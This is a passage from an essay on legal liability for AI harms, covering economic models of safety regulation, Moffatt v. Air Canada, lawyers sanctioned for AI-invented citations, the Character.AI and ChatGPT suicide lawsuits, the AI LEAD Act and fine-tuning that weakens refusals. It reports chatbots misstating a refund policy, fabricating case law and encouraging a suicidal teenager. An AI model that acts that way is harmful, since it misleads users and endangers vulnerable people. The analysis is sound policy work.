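Calabresi and Hirschoff had noticed a related problem in the old rule that a careless victim recovers nothing. Suppose an injurer could prevent a $100 accident for $5, and the victim could prevent it for $50. The injurer may do nothing, knowing that the victim will either take the precaution or lose in court. If the victim takes it, preventing the accident costs $45 more than necessary.

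Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, found that something worse can happen with AI, because the product may end up less safe than if there had been no rule at all. Their mathematical model has two companies. A general producer makes a model and brings it to a safety level *g*. A specialist then adapts it for a particular use and raises its safety to *f*. The two companies share the revenue, which increases with the final level of safety. Each company's costs grow with the square of the safety that it adds, so every improvement is more expensive than the last. In the simplest case, with an equal split of the revenue and the other quantities set to 1, the profits are:

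producer's profit = ½*f* − *g*²

specialist's profit = ½*f* − (*f* − *g*)²

Without regulation, the producer chooses a safety level of 0.25 and the specialist adds another 0.25, for a total of 0.5. Each company earns 0.1875.

Now a regulator requires the specialist, but not the producer, to reach a safety level of at least 0.49, just below the product's current 0.5. Because the producer knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 whatever happens, it can stop spending on safety altogether. The specialist then does all the safety work and is left with a profit of only 0.0049, which is still better than leaving the market. The producer's profit rises to 0.245, and the product's safety falls to 0.49.

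That is a small drop, but with these numbers any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety in the same way, and the worst choice would cut it by almost a quarter. A minimum above 0.5 cannot lower safety, because it is higher than the level the companies were already providing. Laufer and colleagues proved that for any fixed revenue split that gives each company a share, some weak rule of this kind will lower safety.

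Rules for both companies can work much better. If the producer must reach 0.5 and the specialist must reach 1, the product becomes twice as safe as it was without regulation, and each company earns more than before, at 0.25. A simple promise between the companies would not achieve this, because once the producer had done its part, the specialist could earn more by adding less safety than it had agreed to.

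All this concerns minimum standards with penalties, not compensation for victims. The model also assumes that customers pay more for a safer product, which is plausible for a clinic that can see the difference, but less so when the people at risk are strangers to the customer or the defects are hard to see.

The backfiring result may also depend on the details of the model. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, did not find it in a model where one provider sells to several competing businesses. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training, which helps all of its customers, and then bargains with each customer over the fee. Before competing with one another, the customers can do more safety training with data better suited to their work. Only the customers lose money from accidents, though Tsoy reports that making the provider liable leads to a similar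 analysis.

Competition generally makes the customers spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit, but the provider may spend too little because its fees are less than the full benefit of its work. Minimum standards for either side increase spending on safety, but strict ones reduce profits and may slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy limits these conclusions to fairly minor errors, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving unqualified legal advice, and excludes catastrophes.

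The two models differ on whether weak rules backfire, but in both, the company at the top of the chain may do too little if it can leave the problem to the businesses below. This is a reason to be wary of putting all the liability on deployers, even for harms where they would be the better choice if only one party could be liable.

### A doctor who can check the answer

Laufer and colleagues and Tsoy leave out the person who decides whether to trust the AI. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, a University of Barcelona working paper by De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025), focuses on that person. In their model, a decision-maker such as a doctor is considering a risky action that may harm someone else. The developer has already decided how much to spend on making its AI accurate, and customers can't observe this. The AI recommends for or against the action but sometimes hallucinates, and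 its advice is then no better than a coin toss. The doctor can pay to check the advice, though the check may miss a hallucination.

If the doctor is liable for the harm, she checks exactly as much as is socially worthwhile. But the developer spends nothing on accuracy, because it won't have to pay for accidents and its customers won't pay more for an improvement they can't see. If the developer is liable, it does spend on accuracy, but the doctor can pass the loss to the developer by following the AI's advice, so she will often check too little and take too many risks. A doctor with a lot of reputation to lose may instead refuse to use the AI at all, because she knows she wouldn't have enough reason to check it.

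De Chiara and colleagues illustrate this with a risky action that is worth 4 to the decision-maker. The action has a 30% chance of going wrong, in which case it causes harm of 20 to others and the decision-maker loses 4 in reputation. A check costs 0.2 and catches 80% of hallucinations. With these figures, their formulas imply that a liable decision-maker ignores an AI that is reliable less than about 14% of the time, checks one that is reliable 14% to 89% of the time, and trusts a more reliable one without checking. If the developer is liable instead, the decision-maker never checks.

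The better rule overall depends on how reliable the AI would be before the developer spends anything extra. In this illustration, holding the decision-maker liable is better until that starting reliability reaches about 65%, and holding the developer liable is better above that. The exact threshold means little because the figures are made up, but De Chiara and colleagues prove more generally that developer liability is always better once the technology is good enough. Human checks then add little, and only a liable developer has a reason to keep improving the AI. The right rule for the same product may therefore change over time.

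They also considered a compromise in which the decision-maker is liable unless she checked the output, in which case the developer is liable. This gives the decision-maker a reason to check, and it gives the developer a reason to improve the AI as long as it expects her to check. Simple liability for the decision-maker might then be better in only a few situations. But some people will make pointless checks just to shift the loss, and a court needs evidence that a check took place and perhaps also of what it found. A clinic's software could easily record that a doctor had clicked "reviewed", but that would be weak evidence that she had checked the summary.

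Sharing liability creates the same dilemma as in the clinic example. Giving the decision-maker a larger share improves checking but reduces the developer's spending. Better checking can even make the AI worse, because a developer that expects doctors to catch the AI's mistakes has less reason to prevent them.

The model has only one developer, and it assumes that the developer and deployer can pay for all the harm they cause and don't shift liability by contract. Few clinics or app companies could pay for every possible accident, and a deployer that can't pay has less to fear from liability than the model assumes.

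### Can courts find the figures?

In *A Products Liability Framework for AI*, Sharkey (2024) argues that courts should apply cheapest-cost-avoider reasoning to AI. She writes that judges have relied on it whenever they extended products liability to new risks, from cars and mass-produced goods to online shopping, and sees AI as the next step. A court would ask whether the user or the developer was in the better position to prevent the harm. It would not have to work out how a model arrived at a particular answer, which may be impossible.

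The developer may still be liable when someone else builds the final product. As Sharkey explains in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the California Supreme Court has held that component suppliers, too, may be in the best position to ensure a product's safety. She concludes that developers of general-purpose models may be liable for supplying a defective component, even if they try to disclaim responsibility for what their customers build.

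The obvious objection is that courts don't have the figures, and a small change in them can change the answer. If the clinics' checks catch 70% of the missing allergies, the clinics are the better single choice, at a total of $25 million against the developer's $27 million. If the checks catch 60%, the clinics' total rises to $30 million and the developer is the better choice. A judge is unlikely to know whether a tired employee checking summaries catches 60% or 70% of the errors. Hand warned that the quantities in his formula were practically impossible to estimate. Calabresi and Hirschoff's test reduces the problem, because the court only has to compare the parties' positions, but in a close case it still needs a rough idea of what each could have done and at what cost.

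Some harms are also hard to express in money. Ifeoma Ajunwa, reviewing Sharkey's article in the online law journal Jotwell, says products liability may fail to compensate people for reputational damage, which is often speculative or still to come. She adds that what counts as cheap depends on a society's values, and worries that developers will treat liability as permission to "break things and pay damages later".

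Sharkey replies that liability helps produce the missing information. Her main example is medicine. Drug companies must run clinical trials before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug, but some risks appear only when a larger and more varied group of people takes it. The FDA can't closely monitor all 11,000 drugs on the market, and manufacturers know more about their own drugs than it does. Lawsuits reveal hidden dangers, and the threat of being sued gives manufacturers a reason to keep testing. The FDA can then use this information to set better rules.

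Sharkey makes a similar argument about fracking, which extracts oil and gas by pumping fluid into rock at high pressure. When fracking was new, nobody knew enough about the danger to groundwater to write ideal regulations, but liability could serve in their place while people learned more. Insurers can also help, because they gather information about risks from many policyholders. She presents liability as a way to handle this period of uncertainty, to be followed by a combination of regulation and lawsuits.

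This is a good answer to the claim that courts should wait until the risks of AI are clear. Without lawsuits, a developer may have little reason to measure how often its summaries omit an allergy, or a clinic to record how many omissions its staff catch. The answer is weaker for the first cases, which courts must decide before that information exists. Firms may also settle those cases quietly, or avoid running tests whose results could help the next plaintiff. If courts always held the deployer liable, liability would give the developer no reason to investigate, and courts would learn little about what the developer could have done.

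Better information could also change who should be liable. De Chiara and colleagues found that if customers can see how accurate an AI is, holding the decision-maker liable gives the best result for both checking and accuracy. The decision-maker checks when checking is worthwhile, and the developer invests in accuracy because its customers will pay for it. If lawsuits or published tests showed clinics how accurate medical summaries are, the case for holding clinics liable would be stronger than it is while only the developer knows.

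## Air Canada's chatbot and the brokerage: when the deployer is better placed

In the clinic example, the answer depended on made-up figures for how well each side's precautions worked. Courts rarely have such figures, but sometimes one side's advantage is so large that they can decide without them. Deployers most often have that large an advantage when the harm depends on a fact about their own business, such as an airline's refund policy.

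### A refund policy

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought flights there and back for about C$1,640 and applied within a week. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page containing this policy. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot.

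Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it and loses money as a result. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. He awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

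Moffatt could have avoided the loss with almost no effort by clicking on the link. But Rivers pointed out that a customer has no reason to think one part of a company's website is more accurate than another. The airline can also correct the answer once, so that customers don't each have to check it.

Rivers did not say which precautions Air Canada should have taken, but some would have been cheap. An employee could have asked the chatbot the twenty most common questions about refunds and compared the answers with the policy pages. Or the airline could have had the chatbot answer such questions only with a link to those pages. No supplier could have learned Air Canada's refund policy by training a model more carefully, and Air Canada could have changed the policy the next day. The chatbot's answer was also plausible, since another airline might well accept applications after travel.

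A supplier could, however, have known that chatbots sometimes contradict the documents they work from. It would deserve some of the blame if Air Canada had given the chatbot the right page and the chatbot misreported it, but the fault would be the airline's own if the page was outdated or missing. The evidence does not show which happened, because Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked. The conversation took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that month, so the chatbot may not have used a general-purpose model.

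No software supplier was a party to the case, and Rivers did not consider whether one should pay. He based the airline's duty of care on its commercial relationship with its passenger, which a company that only supplied the software would not normally have.

### A brokerage's compliance staff

In *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users' Securities Violations*, published in The Regulatory Review, Jack Solowey of the libertarian Cato Institute applies cheapest-cost-avoider reasoning to finance. He argues that when a brokerage or investment adviser uses a generic model, the firm is far more likely than the developer to be good at preventing securities violations, partly because it can have a dedicated compliance team.

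Suppose the model drafts an email telling a client that a fund will return 8% next year. FINRA, which oversees American brokerages, generally prohibits promissory claims in communications with the public and has told firms they are responsible for what they create with AI, according to an article on the legal site Mondaq. A compliance officer would recognise the problem at once. The developer may not know that the sender is a broker, and the same sentence would be harmless in a novel or a maths exercise. If the firm already reviews its emails to clients, also checking the AI's drafts adds little cost.

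Solowey extends the argument to individuals who trade on their own account. Legal advice about one known activity, he writes, will usually cost less than a compliance program that guards against every possible violation. This argument is less convincing because it compares one user's bill with the cost of protecting all users. If 100,000 people each paid a lawyer $500, they would spend $50 million in total, and a developer might prevent many of the same violations for less. Solowey's conclusion is more plausible for violations that depend on the details of a particular trade than for mistakes the model makes with every user.

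Compliance teams also have trouble with dangers that arise across many firms. According to another Mondaq article, Gary Gensler, then chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), warned that thousands of financial firms might come to rely on a handful of base models. If one model led hundreds of firms to sell the same asset on the same afternoon, each compliance team would see only its own firm's trades, which might all be legal. The developer or a regulator would have a better chance of noticing the pattern.

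Solowey was attacking a bill that, as he described it, would make AI providers liable for their users' violations unless they took reasonable preventive steps. He conceded that having one obvious defendant could make the legal system cheaper to run, but thought the worse incentives would outweigh the savings. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act* (2023), is less hostile to developers than his description suggests. It covered anyone who "directly or indirectly, deploys or causes to be deployed" a model, which clearly includes a brokerage but only arguably a developer. A firm could defend itself by showing that it had taken reasonable steps, such as enforcing written compliance policies. The bill mentioned developers by name only to prevent waivers of their liability for design defects and breaches of implied warranties. A brokerage would thus have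 been liable for how it used the model, and the developer for defects in the model itself.

The bill's sponsors introduced a new version in August 2026. The new version would have the SEC require brokers, dealers and companies that issue securities to test and monitor their AI and keep people overseeing it, according to the *FAIRR Act* summary by PRIA, a legislation tracker. These duties would fall on deployers, much as Solowey would want.

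### Lawyers who file invented citations

Language models sometimes "hallucinate", or present invented information as fact, and lawyers have repeatedly filed the results in court. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, a brief written with ChatGPT cited seven cases that did not exist. A lawyer can catch such a mistake in about a minute by looking up the case in a legal database. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) describes *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a dispute over an Oregon winery in which the plaintiffs' briefs contained 15 invented cases and eight invented quotations. The court found that the lawyers had not checked the citations with a citator, a standard tool for tracing how later courts have treated a case.

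In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (2026), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, listed 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements in one reply brief. It ordered the lawyer, Heather Hersh, to pay $2,500 and said the sanction would probably have been lighter if she had been more forthcoming. Chief Judge Jennifer Elrod wrote that hallucinations arise from the training and structure of AI programs, which only the developer controls. She still held Hersh responsible, because lawyers must verify what they file. Elrod added that ignorance of the risk was no longer an excuse, if it ever had been.

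In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit penalized a lawyer for errors in two briefs he had drafted with AI, even though the software came from an established legal publisher. Steven Howe, who had 40 years' experience and no disciplinary record, had used CoCounsel, a tool from the owner of the legal database Westlaw. The briefs cited real cases but contained three false quotations and misdescribed two rulings. The court refused to pay Howe for the appeal, removed him from the case and sent its opinion to the authorities that could discipline him. His client had to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs.

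Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a database of decisions about AI hallucinations in court filings. It contained 2,184 cases by 10 October 2026, according to the legal-data company Vaquill (2026). American entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and had already reached 361 for 2026. Many of these ended in warnings. Where the database records a sum of money, the median is $3,000, though the winery case cost more than $110,000. In November 2026 the Ohio Supreme Court went further and indefinitely suspended a lawyer who had cited four invented cases and neglected other clients (Court News Ohio, *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations*, 2026).

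Nobody knows how many lawyers use AI, or how many now check its work because they fear a penalty, so the growing count does not show that sanctions have failed. The rulings also don't show that developers should pay nothing, because the courts were disciplining the people who appeared before them and the developers weren't parties. If a client lost a case because of an invented citation and sued both the lawyer and the developer, the court would have to consider what each could have done to prevent the error.

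### Faults that begin with the developer

A developer would have to account for its own conduct in that lawsuit, because it can reduce hallucinations for every user at once. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models make things up partly because training and testing reward guessing. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right gains 0.1 points on average by guessing. If the test instead deducted a point for a wrong answer, guessing would lose 0.8 points on average (0.1 − 0.9), and the model would do better to answer "I don't know".

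Developers can change how they train their models, but Kalai and colleagues think hallucination will persist until the most popular benchmarks stop penalising uncertainty. Until then, a developer that trains its model to be more cautious may fall in the rankings. Developers might also say that some hallucination is unavoidable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a 2024 proof that no language model can be free of it on every possible input. But a developer that can't eliminate the harm can still be the cheapest cost avoider if it can reduce the harm cheaply enough.

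The developer's ability to reduce invented citations is a reason for it to share the loss with the lawyer who relies on them, but not to bear all of it. Looking up a case takes little effort and catches nearly every invented one. The argument for developer liability is much stronger when checking is slow or unreliable, as with summaries of long medical histories, or when the user doesn't know how to check.

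People who represent themselves in court account for 885 of the 1,492 American entries in Charlotin's database. The insurer Nippon Life (2026) is now suing OpenAI over filings of this kind, accusing it of interfering with a contract, practising law without a licence and abuse of process. It alleges that ChatGPT helped Graciela Dela Torre try to reopen a disability claim she had settled. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* reports that she fired her lawyer and filed dozens of motions, and that the insurer wants $10.3 million. The essay blames ChatGPT's design rather than hallucination, because OpenAI had not built it to refuse such work. A refusal would have protected Nippon Life, but refusing all such requests would also deny help to people with good claims who can't afford a lawyer.

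OpenAI replied that the insurer should pursue the people who misuse ChatGPT, according to Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026). There is no separate deployer in this case, so the court must choose between the company and its user. The court may not reach that choice. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, points out that the insurer relied on an Illinois law written for unlicensed individuals rather than the one that bans corporations from providing legal services. The case was still pending in October.

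Small deployers can also object that they cannot test a model they cannot inspect. For local facts this is a poor excuse, since anyone can put questions to a chatbot without seeing its weights. It is a better one for rare errors. If a model makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 conversations, the chance that *n* test conversations all go well is

0.999ⁿ.

This falls below 5% only when *n* reaches about 3,000. At a small shop with 50 customer chats a day, someone would have to read two months of them to have a good chance of seeing the mistake at least once. The developer of a hosted model may be able to run that many tests in an afternoon.

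Even a lone practitioner, however, can find common errors by testing a tool before relying on it, whatever its seller promised. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in specialist legal research tools. Even at 17%, a lawyer who checked 20 separate answers would have about a 98% chance of finding at least one hallucination. Newer tools may well be more accurate, but then the remaining errors will be harder for a small firm to find by testing.

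A deployer may also argue that it can't warn about or check for faults that nobody has told it about. Lawyers could plausibly say this when the first invented cases appeared, as Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* observes, but by now every lawyer should know about the problem. Air Canada never had this excuse, because it knew its own refund policy. The argument does work for faults that only the developer has discovered, which is one reason to require developers to inform deployers. It also works when the developer changes a hosted model without notice. An airline that carefully tested its chatbot on Monday has little reason to test it again on Tuesday unless the developer says the model has changed.

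## Character.AI and Google: the app maker and its technology supplier

The courts judged only Air Canada and the lawyers who used invented citations, because nobody had brought their software suppliers to court. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025), a mother sued both the maker of the Character.AI chatbot app and Google, which had allegedly supplied its technology.

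Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, was 14 when he started using Character.AI in April 2023. The app, which was then rated for ages 12 and over, lets people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, celebrities or therapists. According to Garcia's complaint, Sewell wrote in his journal that he could not go a day without a chatbot playing Daenerys Targaryen, from *Game of Thrones*, and felt he had fallen in love with it. He withdrew to his bedroom and quit the basketball team. His therapist, who didn't know about the app, blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. He found it five days later and asked the chatbot what it would think if he came "home" to it right now. It asked him to, and he killed himself moments later.

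Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. She alleged that the founders had worked at Google on LaMDA, a language model for open-ended conversation. In 2021 Google refused to let them release LaMDA, citing its safety and fairness policies, and some Google employees warned that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to a model's words. The founders began planning their own company while still at Google and left that November. Google later supplied the new company with specialised chips through its cloud service. In August 2024 Google agreed to pay $2.7 billion in a deal that gave it a licence to Character Technologies' model and brought both founders back to Google.

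Character Technologies ran its own model in its own app, so it was both developer and deployer. Google was allegedly the source of the model's design and of the computers that ran it. App companies usually rent a finished model instead, but both arrangements raise the question of when a supplier must pay for harm done by another company's product.

### When the maker of a part is liable

Traynor had held that the manufacturer of a finished product is liable for defects in its components. The component-supplier doctrine covers the company that made the component. Its standard statement is section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary of American law that courts often follow. Under section 5, a supplier is liable if its component is itself defective and the defect causes harm. Fischer (2002) gives the example of coffee beans contaminated with arsenic. A supplier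 of a sound component is liable only if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, and the integration caused the defect that did the harm.

The Tennessee Supreme Court adopted section 5 in *Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (2001). Davis worked on a line of metal presses at a Sharp microwave-oven factory in Memphis. Komatsu made the presses, each with a "light curtain", an infrared beam that stopped the line if anything crossed it. Another company, Orii, designed the layout to Sharp's specifications. The layout put a robot in the path of the last press's beam, so the line could run only with that curtain switched off. Davis reached into that press to remove scrap metal, a colleague restarted the line, and Davis lost three fingers and half his thumb. A federal trial court ruled for Komatsu, partly because its presses were not unreasonably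 dangerous when they left Komatsu's factory.

The federal appeals court then asked the Tennessee court what the state's law on components was. The Tennessee judges found that every court to face the question had adopted the doctrine. They quoted the *Restatement*'s explanation that holding the maker of a sound part liable would be "unjust and inefficient", because the supplier would have to scrutinise a product it had no role in developing. Other courts quoted in the opinion feared that suppliers would need an expert in every customer's line of business. This is cheapest-cost-avoider reasoning, though the courts don't call it that. The company that designs the whole machine already has to understand it, so making the supplier study it too would duplicate that work.

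### Why Garcia's claims against Google survived

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed, including her claim against Google as a component manufacturer. Because Conway was ruling on a motion to dismiss, she had to assume that Garcia's factual allegations were true and decide whether they would support a legal claim. Google's spokesperson said the company "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any component of it, according to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit* (2025).

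Conway did accept that Google would not have supplied a component if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to LaMDA's, which Google had made public. That limit would protect a company that publishes a research paper. It would probably give less protection to one that publishes a model's weights, because other firms then use the model itself and not just the idea.

But besides imitation, Garcia had alleged that the model "was invented and initially built at Google" and that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app. She also alleged that the app could not have existed without Google's chips, and Conway took this as support for the claim that Google had substantially participated in integrating its models. The alleged defect was the model's humanlike manner, which led Sewell to attach too much meaning to its words, almost exactly the problem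 Google's employees had warned about.

The part of the ruling about chips is the least convincing. Conway herself cited a case in which the court decided that a company's work designing car seats with the carmaker Saturn was not substantial participation. Under the *Restatement*'s commentary, which the Tennessee court quoted, technical services or advice are also not enough by themselves. Renting out chips seems further from designing an app than designing a seat is from designing a car. If renting out chips were enough, a cloud company could be liable for the chatbots of any AI developer whose computing it tailored.

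Garcia's second claim against Google, for aiding and abetting, required that Google actually knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product and gave it substantial help. Conway thought Google's internal research on LaMDA's dangers could support an inference that it knew. She also noted that Google tailored its cloud services to Character Technologies, unlike the services of a social media site, which anyone can join.

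If the allegations were true, Google had foreseen the danger years before Sewell downloaded the app, and had avoided it in 2021 by not releasing its chatbot. But by 2023 Character Technologies controlled many of the cheap precautions. Garcia complained that the app did not check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems and did not let them block indecent content. Google could not have added these features to another company's app, though it could perhaps have demanded them before supplying the chips. Conway allowed the negligence claim because the defendants had created a foreseeable risk that they were in a position to control. She did not compare how much control each had.

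She also treated the app as a product for claims about design choices, such as the missing age checks, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations. At that stage, she was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and other families before trial, as Duffy reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The judge dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. The parties settled before anyone had to prove that Google supplied part of the model, so the earlier ruling shows only that such a claim can get past the first stage.

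### A defective part, or a sound part badly used?

Suppose an app company rents a model from its developer through an API and instructs it to play a devoted lover who never drops the role. A user says he is thinking of suicide, and the chatbot encourages him. The developer will say that its model was sound and the app company misused it, while the app company will reply that no sound model would encourage suicide, whatever its instructions.

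Experts could test both claims by replaying the same conversations with different instructions and with a different model. Here are some invented results, showing the number of dangerous replies in 10,000 conversations with suicidal users:

| | Neutral instructions | The app's instructions |
|---|---|---|
| This developer's model | 10 | 400 |
| A rival's model | 8 | 40 |

With neutral instructions, the developer's model is about as safe as its rival. In that respect it resembles Komatsu's press, a safe machine that became dangerous because of someone else's layout. But under the deployer's instructions, the rival's model gives far fewer dangerous replies, which suggests that the developer could have built a safer one. Changing the instructions would have prevented 390 of the 400 dangerous replies, and making the model as safe as its rival under those instructions would have prevented 360,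 so the model was arguably both defective and badly used.

A court could then ask what each fix would cost. The app maker could write new instructions for almost nothing, but it might lose customers if they are paying for a devoted lover who never drops the role. The developer would have to spend more to train the model to step out of any role when a user mentions suicide, but this would protect the users of every role-playing app built on the model. If the developer advertises its model for role-play, it can hardly claim that it didn't foresee this use. A developer would be easier to defend if its model failed only under bizarre instructions that no other customer had written.

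The model that gave the height of a building is probably not a defective component, because refusing such questions would make the model worse for nearly everyone. If anyone is liable in that case, it should usually be the app company.

Warnings follow a similar division. A supplier generally has to warn only about the risks of its own part, not those of the system around it, as Faegre Drinker explains in *A Component Part Supplier's Duty to Warn* (2021). A model's developer should therefore tell customers if the model tends to stay in a role with a suicidal user, because that is a risk of the model itself, but it generally doesn't have to warn them about an app's failure to check ages.

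The cost argument for sparing suppliers from liability is also weaker for a hosted model than for a press. Komatsu would have had to study Sharp's factory to discover that the layout disabled the light curtain. The developer of a hosted model receives the app's instructions along with the users' messages, and could use software to search for the words "never drop the role". It wouldn't know how old the users are or what the app's advertisements promise them, but it could catch the worst combinations without an expert in every customer's business.

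Most developers of hosted models would not be liable for participating in a customer's design, because an app company that signs up online and follows the public documentation gets no more help than any other customer. A developer could be liable if its engineers help write the app's instructions or train a special version of the model for it. This gives developers an incentive not to help with an app's design, even when their engineers know best how to make it safe. The *Restatement*'s exemption for technical services and advice reduces the problem, but a developer that read Conway's ruling might not want to rely on the exemption.

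### Raine v. OpenAI: one company in both roles

None of this matters much in *Raine v. OpenAI*, because OpenAI both trained the model and ran the app. Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company in San Francisco in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, claiming wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they alleged that OpenAI used technology to block users seeking copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. If so, the company had already paid for much of the precaution, though cutting off a suicidal person mid-conversation might sometimes make things worse.

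OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and had not caused his death, as Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company added that Adam had told the chatbot he'd had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. The referrals help OpenAI show that it took precautions, but they also let his parents ask why ChatGPT never did more after responding to the danger so many times.

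*Raine* is still unresolved. In February 2026 a judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 lawsuits over ChatGPT (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). The Superior Court of California's order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lists *Raine*. By July there were about two dozen suits, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). The families were still litigating in the San Francisco court at the start of December (KQED, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*). Microsoft is also a defendant in the coordinated cases. If the plaintiffs argue that it is liable as a supplier to OpenAI, the court may have to answer the question that *Garcia* left open. California's rule on components is much the same as section 5 (Justia, *CACI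 No. 1208. Component Parts Rule*).

### The AI LEAD Act

A bill in Congress would settle some of these questions by statute. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) in September 2025, citing the deaths of teenagers who had used chatbots. The bill tracker PolicyRisk, in *AI LEAD Act*, still listed it as "Introduced" at the end of August 2026, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in January 2027. Hawley has since joined Senator Chris Murphy in a separate bill on hacking by AI agents, described in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026).

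Section 101 of the AI LEAD Act would make a developer liable in four situations:

- It was careless in designing the system.
- It was careless in providing instructions or warnings.
- The system did not live up to an express promise.
- The system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when someone used or misused it in a foreseeable way.

In the last situation, the developer would be liable however careful it had been, unless another firm's substantial modification was the sole cause of the harm. To prove a defective design, the victim would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative existed, and a comparison with a rival's model would help. Developers would not have to warn of obvious risks, but courts would presume that a risk is not obvious to anyone under 18.

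Under section 102, a deployer would be liable as if it were a developer if it intentionally misused the system, contrary to its intended use, and thereby caused the harm. The same would apply if it made a "substantial modification", meaning a deliberate change that the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated, and that alters the system's purpose, function or design. A use that the developer intended counts as neither. If the developer has not specified an intended use, the court would infer one from the developer's target market and how it distributed the system.

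This would protect many deployers, since developers sell general-purpose models for almost everything. A clinic that used a model to summarise notes, as its developer intended, would have neither modified nor misused it. Under section 302, the court would have to dismiss the clinic from the case if the clinic asked, as long as the developer was a party and could pay.

If the developer bore the whole loss in the earlier example of the missing allergies, the clinics would stop checking summaries, and the total cost would be $27 million a year instead of $17 million. The same rule would work best for the missing test results, which the clinics could hardly ever catch. The clinics might still bear some liability, because the bill would override state law only where the two conflict, and a patient could perhaps sue them for ordinary medical negligence.

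The bill's effect on an app company is less clear. The bill defines a developer as anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" an AI system, and it counts an application as an AI system. A company that builds a wellbeing app on a rented model could therefore be the developer of the app, while the model's maker is the developer of the model. Each would then be liable for its own mistakes. If a court instead treated the app company as only a deployer, the company could escape liability under the bill for a careless system prompt, provided the model's maker had intended such uses.

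Under the bill, the deployer may also be liable to the same extent as the developer would have been if the developer is insolvent, outside the court's jurisdiction or otherwise unable to answer for the harm. Courts used a similar argument against Amazon when its sellers failed to appear. The rule would give deployers a reason to choose suppliers that can pay damages, but a small business might have to pay for a flaw it had no means of finding. The deployer could claim its losses and legal fees back from the developer, but that right is worth little if the developer is bankrupt. Foreign developers would have to appoint an agent in the United States to receive legal papers, which would make them easier to sue but wouldn't ensure that they have any money there.

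Section 201 would bar developers from unreasonably limiting their liability in contracts with deployers. If both firms contributed to the harm, each could be "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". That wording combines two normally incompatible rules, so in the earlier example of a $100,000 loss and an insolvent deployer, a court could read it as requiring the developer to pay either the full amount or only its own 30%.

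## Fine-tuning that weakens safeguards

Under the AI LEAD Act, a developer would not be strictly liable if another firm's substantial modification was the sole cause of the harm. That exception is hard to apply to fine-tuning, which can unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards.

Suppose an education company fine-tunes a model on thousands of worked answers to algebra homework and sells the result as a tutor for high-school students. The developer's original model refused to help with fraud, but the tutor sometimes agrees, even though the company's training data contained nothing harmful. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, gave a similar example and thought it unclear whether anyone would be liable under the law at the time.

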